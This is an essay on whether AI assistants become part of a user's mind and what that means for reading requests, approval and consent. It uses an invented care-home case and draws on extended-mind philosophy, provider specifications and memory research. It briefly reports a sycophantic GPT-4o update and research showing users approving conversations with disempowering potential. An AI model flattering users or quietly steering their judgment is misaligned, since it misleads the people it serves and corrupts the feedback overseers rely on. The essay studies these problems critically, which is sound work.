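# AI Assistants as Part of the User's Mind and What That Means for User Consent

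## What assistants assume about a user's requests, approval and consent

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks through conversation. Providers, the companies that train, run and update assistants, want them to act as users and society would wish, and researchers call this problem alignment. Providers can't directly observe what people want, so they infer it from what users ask for, approve of and permit. These signs are harder to interpret when people do their thinking with the assistant. An idea from one of the assistant's replies can appear in a user's request weeks later, and the user may sincerely believe that she came up with it. She might be right if, as some philosophers hold, a tool in constant use can literally be part of its user's mind.

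An invented case makes the problem concrete. Ana's mother is eighty-one, lives alone and fell twice over the winter. In early March Ana asks an assistant about grab rails and visiting carers. The reply covers both and adds, near the end, that a residential care home might be worth considering. Ana had not thought of a home, doesn't much like the idea and moves on. She comes back most evenings to ask about medication, costs and her own tiredness. By the end of the month she thinks her mother should move into a home, and she believes she worked this out for herself. She asks the assistant to draft an email to a home nearby. She reads the draft, gives it a thumbs-up and sends it. A week later she signs the home's residence agreement as her mother's legal representative. (Whether her mother agrees matters a great deal in life; the case leaves it aside to keep the focus on Ana.)

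Nothing here makes the home a bad choice, and the assistant neither lied to Ana nor pressed her.

Her instruction to write the email is a *request*, meaning what a user asks an assistant to do, taken as evidence of what the user wants. Her thumbs-up is an *endorsement*, meaning any approval of an output, an idea or a desire, from a tap on a button to agreement after careful reflection. Her signature is supposed to express *informed consent*, meaning permission that a person gives intentionally, with understanding of what she permits, and without controlling influence. Here she gives that permission to the care home, but a user gives the same sort of permission to an assistant when she lets it send emails or pay a deposit in her name.

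Anyone who treats these acts as signs of what Ana wants assumes one of two things. The first is that she already wanted it before the assistant influenced her, so her words report that want. The second is that she can judge the want independently of the assistant, wherever it came from, for example by visiting the home or talking to her brother. The first assumption is half true. Before she opened the app, Ana wanted her mother to be safe but did not want a care home. If the assistant treats her email request as new evidence that she wants a care home, it is partly counting its own suggestion as evidence.

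People pick up wants from doctors, friends and advertisements all the time, and a standard that rejected every want with an outside cause would leave nobody with any. Influence alone therefore doesn't seem to be the problem. An assistant differs from these other influences because, when a user repeats its suggestion, the same system takes the idea as her instruction. It may also store the idea as a fact about her and pass her approval on for use in training later models.

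### How a user's approval enters training

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline how developers usually build an assistant. They first train a large language model on a vast body of text, then adjust it, historically with human feedback above all. In a common version, developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people prefer. Its scores then serve as the reward while they train the assistant further. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for reply $y$ in conversation $x$, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

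$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

and training adjusts $r$ until these chances fit the choices that raters actually made. The conversation $x$ enters the formula as a given. There is no term for how Ana came to make the request that $x$ contains, or for whether she would have made it without the reply she read in March.

Ordinary users supply some of this feedback. In its account of a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree), OpenAI said it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down on ChatGPT responses to teach its models. It also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it doesn't address Ana's case, because she may well be satisfied for years.

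Sharma and colleagues have evidence that users can approve of conversations that may be bad for them. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than usual. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

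The finding has limits. People who leave ratings may not resemble those who don't, and the tool measured only the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterward. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer. Even so, a high rating doesn't establish that a conversation left the user's judgment intact. The tool also might not have flagged Ana's conversation in March, because she never asked the assistant to decide anything for her.

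Human ratings are no longer the only source of an assistant's assumptions about what users mean. Providers also write documents, called specifications or constitutions, that describe how they want an assistant to behave, and they generate training examples from them. These documents openly state how the assistant should interpret a user's words.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

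OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values as well as their instructions. Faithfulness to human intent is the first of the Spec's five values. By Constantin's (2026) summary in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model, which the Spec now calls GPT, should understand what people actually want rather than follow instructions word for word.

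A model that only follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval fails in cases its users did not foresee, according to an OpenAI passage quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI instead wants GPT to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more deliberately. GPT can then raise these points, as it might with someone about to send an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz adds that GPT should check with users when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection.

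This gives Ana some protection, since a good assistant might ask whether she has seen the home or talked to her mother. But the check depends on GPT predicting that she might have second thoughts, and she shows no sign of any. If GPT did ask whether she was sure, she would say yes and mean it, partly because she thinks she reached the conclusion alone.

Two other provisions complicate her case. The first concerns memory. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how past conversations, stored memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Suppose the assistant suggested a care home to Ana and then saved a note that she is looking for one. It would later treat its own suggestion as information about her. The record of who raised the idea may be gone by then. In the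 previous edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) warned that ChatGPT conversations can grow longer than the model can process, so that some of the history is dropped, possibly without the user knowing.

The second provision is the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions prevail. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, developers, users, and weak defaults that context can override. The assistant's own messages rank below all of these and have no authority. Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new edition. The sentence about care homes in the March reply therefore has no authority, while the same idea, typed by Ana four weeks later, has a user's authority. Ranking messages by who sent them is a sensible way to stop a malicious web page from giving the assistant orders, but it was not designed to identify where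 an idea originated.

OpenAI gives users' instructions so much weight on principle. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company values human autonomy, and that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. The new edition lists human agency among its five values, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI pledged not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports no change to that pledge.

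Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (January 2026) generally favors cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules, but keeps firm rules for some cases, such as those where their absence would invite manipulation. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of the document, ask Claude to interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally and to look for the deeper goal behind it. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, while giving weight to her long-term wellbeing. A user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. Claude must not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. As a rule of thumb, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

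Ana's assistant passes the disclosure test easily. It would have no reason to hide that it mentioned a care home in March, but the subject never comes up. The test detects influence that somebody would want to conceal, and this influence went unnoticed without any concealment.

Both companies also rely on what a user would endorse on reflection, which assumes she can reflect from a standpoint the assistant hasn't already shaped. That assumption is open to doubt if Ana reflects in the same chat window.

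All of this describes the companies' aims. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between what developers promise in such documents and what their models do.

### Being, feeling and remembering

People who say an assistant has become "part of how I think" may mean any of three things, and the differences matter for consent.

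People who call an assistant part of the user's mind may mean it literally. According to the extended mind thesis, things outside the body can be part of a person's mind if the person uses them constantly, can access them easily and trusts them automatically. Whether an assistant qualifies depends on its role in the person's thinking, and the person's own impressions don't settle the question. Suppose Ana keeps her mother's medication schedule in the assistant, consults it several times a day and acts on it without double-checking. The schedule might then count as part of her memory, even though she always calls it "the app's list" and never thinks of it as something in her head.

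Or they may mean that the output *feels* like their own thought as it arrives. Ana types half a sentence to her brother, and the software suggests the rest, which seems to be exactly what she was about to write. This can happen on her first day with a program, long before anyone could call it part of her mind. She may still remember the next morning that the software finished the sentence.

Users may also remember the output as their own. Psychologists call this source misattribution, which means assigning an idea to the wrong origin. It can happen even if the idea didn't feel like the user's own at first. When Ana first read about the care home, it struck her as someone else's idea, and a slightly unwelcome one. Source misattribution doesn't require an extended mind either, since people can come to remember a remark they overheard once on a bus as their own.

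If the assistant is part of Ana's mind, its suggestion was arguably never an outside influence, so there is much less reason to worry that someone else steered her consent. The new worry is that the provider can change that part of her mind with a software update. Ana might also sign without asking what the suggestion was based on, because people have less reason to question a thought that already seems to be theirs. She would then understand less about what she was agreeing to.

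The memory error causes harm later. Ana may have weighed the idea carefully at every stage and still be unable to say where it came from, so she can't allow for its source. If the provider had taken a fee from care homes for recommendations, she would have no reason to ask about it. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages drafted by the AI and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Those users could disown the words because they still knew which ones were the AI's. Ana can't disown the care home idea in this way, and a researcher reading her transcripts would find no expression of regret to count.

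## Whether an assistant can be part of a user's mind

Ana's medication schedule resembles a famous example in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere, writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is healthy, hears about the same exhibition, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people aren't thinking about most of their beliefs at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her.

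Nobody describes Inga as believing that her memory holds the museum's address and then consulting her memory. Otto uses his notebook with as little thought, so it explains nothing to say, as a skeptic would, that he believed only that the address was in his notebook and formed a belief about the museum when he read it. Clark and Chalmers add a twin who is identical to Otto inside the skin but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. If beliefs explain where people walk, the two men believe different things because their notebooks differ.

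Clark and Chalmers base the story on a rule that they illustrate with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to select it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which they would otherwise have to work out in their heads. Suppose that a brain implant did the rotating instead. Most people would count that as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no important difference between the implant and the button except that the implant is inside the skull. The rule, which they call the *parity principle*, is that if a part of the world functions as a process we would readily call cognitive in the head, that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

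The button example supports the claim that a tool can be part of how someone solves a problem, and the notebook example supports the claim that a tool can hold someone's beliefs. Some philosophers call the first extended cognition and the second the extended mind, as Clowes, Smart and Heersmink note in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024). An assistant might be part of a user's problem-solving without holding any of the user's beliefs, or the reverse.

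### The trust-and-glue conditions

The parity principle needs limits. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, quotes Clark's remark that an analysis would have little value if it credited him with knowing every fact in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* because he had paid the installments and found space in his garage.

Clark and Chalmers therefore ask what makes Otto's notebook such a clear case. He rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically believes what he reads there. Philosophers call these the trust-and-glue conditions. Otto also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

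Clark and Chalmers themselves doubt whether a belief requires past endorsement. A person can perhaps acquire a belief she never endorsed, through subliminal perception or because somebody tampered with her memory. The requirement would also make a person's history part of what it is for her to believe something. They are willing to drop it, or to keep it as long as present features matter more than history. Without the requirement, though, someone who consults an online encyclopedia all day and trusts it completely would seem to believe every article in it already, including the ones she will never open. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat, and Smart lists a version of it for the internet.

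*Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later reply to critics, uses only constant use, easy access and automatic belief as criteria for whether something is part of a person's mind. By these criteria, Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but a book on a shelf at home is not part of its owner's. Looking things up on Google with a phone doesn't qualify because the user doesn't automatically believe the results. Other people usually don't qualify either, though Clark allows rare exceptions.

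### How an assistant with memory does on each condition

An assistant that remembers its user stores information she entered herself, like Ana's schedule, and notes it has written about her. It also composes new answers whenever she asks for them.

Constant use is the easiest condition to meet. Otto checks his notebook before saying he doesn't know something, and Ana does the same with the schedule. She uses the assistant less consistently for larger decisions. She consults it most evenings, but she also talks to her brother and makes some decisions in the car.

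Access is more complicated. Otto carries his entries with him in the notebook, whereas a phone, as Smart points out, doesn't contain the online information it displays, so a user without a signal can't reach it. Clark and Chalmers consider brief interruptions harmless, because Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. They would worry only if the notebook were often missing when Otto needed it. An assistant does fairly well by that standard. Still, Clark, interviewed by Frankel (2025) in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, is concerned about what happens to people who depend on such services if a power cut or a cyberattack makes them unavailable. Otto also reads his own words, while Ana gets a newly worded reply to her question, which might merge two entries or leave one out.

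The schedule meets the condition of automatic belief, but the assistant's answers don't. Ana acts on the schedule without double-checking it, whereas she noticed the care-home suggestion in March, didn't much like it and moved on. By Clark and Chalmers's test, the suggestion came from outside her mind when it arrived, even if the schedule in the same app was already part of her memory. They expect this sort of difference, and suggest that a waiter at a favorite restaurant could hold a customer's beliefs about her favorite meals without holding any of her other beliefs.

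Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that people should not believe an assistant automatically, because language models tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right. A sensible user checks, and a model that its user checks is "consulted, not extended." Clark similarly told Frankel that people should be less trusting and treat the AI like a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes "entirely off the rails". Otto, by contrast, trusts his notebook automatically. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark accepts that if Otto noticed someone meddling with the notebook and grew cautious, it would stop being part of his mind. So a user who follows Clark's advice keeps the assistant outside her mind, at least by the original conditions, and the users who check least come closest to extending their minds.

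If the thesis requires past endorsement, the assistant's new answers can't be part of Ana's mind, because she can't have already accepted a sentence that the assistant hasn't written yet. Her schedule meets the requirement because she entered it herself. A saved note that she is looking for a care home would be an odd case, because she might never have read it, and she would have rejected it in early March but agreed with it in April.

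New answers are also harder to count as stored beliefs because they vary. Otto's notebook gives 53rd Street every time he looks. A language model usually picks each next word from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get different answers on Monday and Tuesday. Before Ana asks whether her mother should move, there may be no fact about which answer she would get, and so no definite belief to credit her with. Human memory varies too. Clark discusses the opposite complaint, that the text in a notebook is too static to resemble memory, and he accepts that human recall is partly reconstruction because a person's mood, her goals and things she learned later all affect what she remembers. This comparison helps the case for counting the assistant's answers as stored beliefs when only the wording varies, as when it gives the right dose in a different sentence. It is less convincing when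 the verdict changes, because we would hesitate to say that a person had a view of care homes if it flipped every time she consulted it.

The case for counting the assistant as part of Ana's *reasoning* is stronger. When she compares the costs of carers and a home, the assistant does the sums and sets out options, and she rejects some and asks about others. If a part of her brain did those sums, we would call it thinking. This case doesn't depend on Ana having a stored belief, so it matters much less that the assistant's answers are new.

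A tool that meets the conditions for being part of a user's mind today may not meet them next year. *Rethinking human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) proposes adding a condition called maintainability, which requires that people remain able to judge whether the tool still qualifies. The fear is that an AI system may come to influence its user's goals, and with them her judgment of the system. Maintainability is a sensible requirement for a tool, but it seems too strict as a test of what belongs to a mind, since people have little power to check their own memories either.

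### Objections to the extended mind

Some philosophers deny that a tool is part of its user's mind, however well it meets these conditions. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, whose 2001 paper Clark answers in *Memento's Revenge*, accept that minds could extend beyond the body in some other species but deny that human minds do. They are best known for arguing that defenders of the extended mind mistake coupling for constitution. Two things are coupled if they interact closely, but that doesn't make one a part of the other. A singer adjusts to her accompanist's piano note by note, but the piano is still not part of her voice. In the same way, Otto's notebook can guide him at every step and still be something his mind uses, not a part of it.

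Clark replies that nobody thinks the notebook can think by itself, but neither can a single neuron, and neurons are parts of minds. He says what matters is the role a component plays in the larger system. This shows that a part of a mind needn't be able to think, but it doesn't show which of the things that interact with a mind are parts of it. The trust-and-glue conditions are supposed to settle that, but a critic can object that they only measure how close the coupling is. The comparison with a neuron also suits a notebook better than an assistant, which can talk to other people while Ana is asleep. An assistant is more like the spouse or secretary who, Clark and Chalmers suggest, could in principle hold some of a person's beliefs.

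Adams and Aizawa also argue that the notebook's ink marks mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them, whereas they think brain states have meaning without any such agreement. Clark answers that ordinary thinking uses conventional symbols too, as when someone pictures overlapping circles to work out how two groups are related. He also imagines a Martian whose brain stores images of printed words and reads them later, and says we would surely count those images as part of its memory. Adams and Aizawa concede that they don't know how much of a cognitive process must have meaning of its own, and Clark thinks that concession settles the matter.

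Adams and Aizawa also doubt that any science could cover notebooks, photo albums and phones together. Human memory follows regular patterns, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, but these tools have no such patterns in common. Clark thinks it is too early to tell. He suspects that processes within the brain differ from one another as much as they differ from Otto's use of his notebook.

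Keith Butler objects that the brain always makes the final decision. Ana could argue the same, since the assistant only made suggestions and she decided. Clark replies by applying that standard inside the head. If only the frontal lobes made the final decision, the rest of the brain would not count as part of the mind, and neither would anything a person knows but isn't currently using to decide. He seems right that a mind includes more than whatever makes the decision. But the fact that Ana made the final decision may still matter to whether she consented, even if it doesn't determine what is part of her mind.

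Kim Sterelny's objection bears most directly on commercial assistants. Information inside the body passes between parts that evolved to cooperate, while notebooks and screens are in a shared space where other people can deceive and sabotage, so people learn to be wary of what they find there. Clark replies that people are often less wary than this suggests. Viewers of a short film can miss a major change to the scene, apparently because they rely on it to stay the same. He treats how cautious a person is about a source as a good guide to whether it works like an internal one. That seems fair for a paper notebook, because if Otto doesn't worry about forgers, there probably aren't any. But an assistant comes from a company with its own interests, and a user who isn't cautious may not have thought about them.

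Many critics prefer *embedded cognition*, which Clowes and colleagues trace to Robert Rupert's work in 2004. On this view, outside tools influence thinking, sometimes profoundly, but the thinking itself stays inside the person. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (2018) explains that the dispute is over whether anything in the environment can literally be part of someone's mind. The two sides can agree on every observation of Otto. Both expect him to get lost without his notebook, but they disagree about whether he has then lost a tool or part of his memory. Measuring how well people do with and without a tool therefore won't settle the dispute. The embedded view has the advantage of keeping the ordinary boundary of the mind. Clark and Chalmers claim a different kind of simplicity, because they can explain Otto's walk and Inga's in the same way.

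### Extension and generative AI

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark still argues that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he believes that an AI system can in principle be part of an extended mind, and he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning careful habits about what to delegate. Such care may be compatible with automatic belief. For example, Ana could test the assistant's answers about medication against the pharmacist's for a month and then rely on them without checking each one. This works best if the assistant's behavior doesn't change after the test.

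Clark has also worked with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes on language models that retrieve documents and use them when answering. Margondai and colleagues report that the three argue this design is similar in structure to the extended mind thesis. The model relies on its documents somewhat as Otto relies on his notebook. This comparison makes extension easier to picture, but because it puts the model in Otto's place, it gives little reason to think that the model is part of the user.

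Margondai and colleagues favor Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo's account of *AI extenders*, which are AI systems that supply a cognitive ability while coupled to a user. The user doesn't have to believe an extender's output automatically, so a translator who questions every third sentence of the software's draft can still be using one. The account also allows for differences between AI and a notebook. Because an extender is capable and adapts to its user, the user may lose the ability it supplies or become dependent on it, and others may manipulate her through it.

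Dropping the requirement that users automatically believe what a system tells them makes the idea fit sensible users, but *Memento's Revenge* used that requirement to keep Google searches out of the mind. Without it, many things that Clark left outside the mind could count as extenders. The concept is useful for asking what a person can do with a system and what she can do after losing it, but it is less useful for deciding whether the system's suggestions are her own thoughts.

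Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) think that generative AI needs its own category. Early work on the extended mind dealt mostly with notebooks and other things that stay as their owners leave them. Later theorists considered materials such as a potter's clay, which helps determine the pot's shape by how it responds to the hands. With generative AI, as Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo put it, the clay has started to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements. They call the result *midtended* cognition, placing it between "intended" and "extended". It occurs when a generative system's contributions become constitutive of a person's intentional production of something and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over it.

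Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo open with an example involving two people. A speaker at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too… and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it and carries on. He already held the opinion, and he made the word his own by accepting it. They rank such exchanges by *depth*, which increases as the two parties contribute smaller pieces. Trading whole texts or paragraphs is conversation, while midtention happens at the level of words and below. They also measure *width*, or how much context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written or read.

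By this account, Ana's evening exchanges with the assistant are conversations, because she reads a complete reply and responds to it. When software finishes a half-written sentence in a message to her brother, the sentence is midtended if she accepts the completion as part of what she means to say. The care-home idea came through conversation, so even this account, which was designed for generative AI, gives little support to the view that the idea was hers from the start.

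Authorship in this definition depends partly on how things seem to the user, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge the danger in this. They imagine a diner wearing AI glasses with a small speaker. When she hesitates over the wine list, the glasses whisper the name of a wine. The glasses have information about her tastes and the meal, and she might have picked that wine herself, but two others on the list would have suited her just as well, and the producer of this one had paid for promotion. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo conclude that a sense of authorship doesn't guarantee that a choice is authentic.

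### Tools that disappear from attention

Philosophers call a tool *transparent in use* when a skilled user stops noticing it, as when a blind man feels the pavement and forgets his cane. This has long looked like a sign that the tool has become part of its user. But people also call a thing transparent when they can see how it works. The difference hardly matters for a cane, which has almost no inner workings, but Michael Wheeler (2019) points out that a smart device can disappear from its user's attention while its workings stay opaque to her.

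Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, who cite Wheeler on this problem, give the example of a smart racket that anticipates its player and adjusts her movements to improve her game. She isn't fully aware of the adjustments and feels an unbroken flow of action, as if the racket were simply doing what she wants. That smoothness would be good evidence that the stroke was all her own if the racket were ordinary, but it is little evidence with a smart racket, because a correction that served the manufacturer's purposes could feel just as smooth.

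Otto's notebook was transparent in both senses, since he could use it without thinking and could read exactly what he had written there. This may be why it seemed so harmless for him to believe it automatically. A user who says an assistant feels like part of her mind is describing only transparency in use. Clark and Chalmers give such feelings little weight as evidence for or against something being part of the mind. They would say the robot in the *Terminator* films has memory even though it recalls information by seeing it displayed before its eyes, which must feel strange.

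### What depends on the answer

Clowes and colleagues use a fictional recruitment consultant, Janet, to show why the dispute has practical consequences. Janet evaluates job candidates with an AI system and relies on it in a way that meets the conditions for it to count as part of her mind. Then someone discovers that the system discriminates by a characteristic such as gender or ethnicity. If the system is only a tool, responsibility seems to shift to the developer, who supplied an opaque program that influenced her. If it is part of Janet's mind, then her own mind made the biased decisions, and people are usually responsible for what their minds decide. They compare Janet to Anna, an architect who works with design software. Few people would credit Anna's designs to the software's creator, and if Anna deserves credit for the designs, Janet seems to deserve blame for the biased decisions.

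The comparison isn't quite fair to Janet. Anna earns credit by controlling the software skillfully, and we can admire that skill even if we regard the software as a tool. Janet's system meets the conditions for extension partly because she doesn't question its output. We can blame her for that even if we consider the system a tool, as we might blame a driver who never has her brakes checked, and we can blame the developer for introducing a prejudice even if we consider the system part of her mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* also mentions a broader version of the extended mind, in which a person and her surroundings together make up a hybrid system. The decisions would then come from Janet and her surroundings together, and she might be responsible for only part of them. Whether the system is part of Janet's mind therefore affects where we look first, but to divide the blame we would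 also want to know who could have discovered the bias.

Ana's request raises the same choice. If the assistant is part of her mind, the email to the care home is the product of her own mind, part of which runs on the provider's servers. If the assistant is a tool, the email partly reflects the provider's influence on her. The provider can't adopt one description for everybody, because whether the assistant is part of a user's mind depends on how she uses it and how much she trusts it. To find out, the provider would have to monitor each user closely. Clowes and colleagues point out that such monitoring raises privacy concerns, and these are especially awkward if the company might be inspecting somebody's mind.

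People can misremember where an idea came from whether or not an assistant is part of their mind. Frankel describes a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help themselves remember it. The researchers secretly added a word to the typed list, and the volunteers became highly confident that it had been on the original. They were wrong about the word whether we call the typed list part of their memory or an aid to it. Ana makes the same kind of mistake about the care-home idea, and deciding whether the assistant is part of her mind wouldn't help her remember the reply in March.

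Unnoticed influence doesn't depend on where the mind's boundary lies either. The diner orders the promoted wine without knowing about the payment, whether or not the glasses are part of her mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes a related argument that taking away a system someone is reasoning with calls for a justification in proportion to what she loses, even if the system only supports her thinking from outside. Clark and Chalmers had suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with her person, which bears on whether a provider needs a user's consent to update her assistant. The user has reason to object to a harmful change whether or not the assistant is part of her mind, provided that she notices it.

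## Why people remember an assistant's ideas as their own

Ana remembers the idea from the reply she read in March but has forgotten the reply itself. Psychologists distinguish between *item memory*, which is recognizing that something has come up before, and *source memory*, which is knowing where, when or how it came up. People often have item memory without source memory.

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the usual explanation, the source monitoring framework, in *Source Monitoring* (1993). Source monitoring is the mental process of judging where a memory, idea or belief came from. The review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013) still rated the framework the most plausible account of how people mistakenly claim other people's ideas.

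### How people work out where a memory came from

The framework starts from the claim that memories aren't stored with labels showing where they came from. When Ana remembers the thought "Mum should move into a home", she has to infer whether she read it, heard it from her brother or came up with it herself, based on whatever else she remembers with it.

Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia article, also called *Source Monitoring*, that a person stores some features of an event as it happens, such as the place, the people, how she felt and what she was thinking. Later she recalls only some of these features, and she compares them with what she expects of memories from different sources. Events that people saw or heard tend to leave more detail about sights, sounds, times and places. Things they imagined or worked out tend to leave more traces of mental effort, which psychologists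 call *cognitive operations*. So a memory full of sights and sounds seems like something that happened, while a memory full of reasoning seems like one's own thinking. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that she heard it on the radio.

People usually make these judgments quickly, without deliberating. They check more carefully when a mistake would be costly or when something doesn't fit. For example, someone may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town at the time. Nothing has prompted Ana to check, because nobody has asked her whose idea the care home was and she remembers nothing that contradicts her belief that it was hers.

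When people remember little about how they came by an idea, they judge its source by weaker clues, such as how familiar it seems. Another clue is *fluency*, the ease with which they take in or recall the idea, which they can mistake for a sign that they produced it themselves. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) suspect in *The AI Memory Gap* that language models make this mistake especially easy to make because they write so fluently. People also rely on plausibility. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, they may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Similarly, Ana might assume that the care home was her idea because a worried daughter would be likely to think of one.

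Johnson and Mitchell stress that the same process produces both accurate and mistaken judgments. Mistakes become more common when sources resemble each other, when a person's attention is divided, and when she is too absorbed in her own feelings to notice the details of what is going on. The three experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* confirmed that similar sources, distraction and the setting in which people try to remember affect how often they mistake someone else's response for their own. Most of these conditions were present during Ana's evenings with the assistant. She was tired and worried, and the reply about care homes looked like every other reply on the screen.

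Mental effort is a more reliable clue than fluency to whose idea something was, so it can mislead people more seriously. People generally remember what they produced themselves better than what they read or heard, which psychologists call the *generation effect*. They also tend to treat traces of effort in a memory as a sign that the thought was theirs. This works well as long as people put effort only into their own ideas, but Ana spent a month working on someone else's.

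### Experiments on claiming other people's ideas

*Cryptomnesia*, or unconscious plagiarism, means unknowingly presenting someone else's idea as one's own. Stories about it are common in music and literature, but a songwriter accused of copying has an obvious reason to say he forgot the original. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy therefore studied it in the laboratory in 1989. According to The Marginalian (2014), students in groups of four took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall only her own examples, and finally to add new ones that nobody had mentioned.

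The last two tasks can produce different mistakes. A student may recall a neighbor's answer as her own, forgetting who said it, or offer an old answer as new because she doesn't notice that anyone has said it. Ana makes the first mistake. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that Brown and Murphy's participants took other people's ideas for their own at a rate of 3 to 9 percent.

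Some of those errors may not have been sincere. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) note in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* that Brown and Murphy made students write down as many answers as they had originally given. A student who could remember only three of her four answers still had to supply a fourth, so she might have written a neighbor's answer while suspecting it wasn't hers. Many later experimenters let people leave blanks, and the errors persisted.

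The effect also occurs when the partner is a computer. In Marsh and Bower's *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. The tasks in the two studies differed too much to conclude that people plagiarize computers more readily than classmates.

Landau and Marsh (1997) studied the same kind of joint puzzle-solving in *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*. According to Zindulka and colleagues, the study showed that people who alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out an experimenter's sentences later misremembered the source of much of the material. Producing answers normally helps people remember them, but when a person's own material closely resembles someone else's, it can be harder to remember whose was whose.

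The experiments closest to Ana's case concern what people do with an idea after they hear it. Stark, Perfect and Newstead, in *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (2005), added a stage between the group session and the memory test. Participants imagined and rated a quarter of the group's ideas, thought of improvements to another quarter, and only heard another quarter again. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, summarize the findings of this and their later studies. Imagining an idea did not make people more likely to claim it as their own. Improving an idea once could triple the rate at which people claimed it, even when the experimenters offered them money to avoid plagiarism. Improving it on two occasions could raise the number of plagiarized ideas thirteenfold. A longer delay before the test strengthened the effect of improvement.

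The researchers tested whether people claim improved ideas because those ideas are more detailed or because they are better. To test the effect of detail, they asked people to imagine ideas that somebody else had already improved. This did not increase plagiarism. To test the effect of quality, they gave the ideas arbitrary ratings from satisfactory to excellent and told participants that the ratings came from a panel of judges. The ratings did not affect how often people recalled someone else's idea as their own. It also made no difference if the idea came from a partner who posed as an expert.

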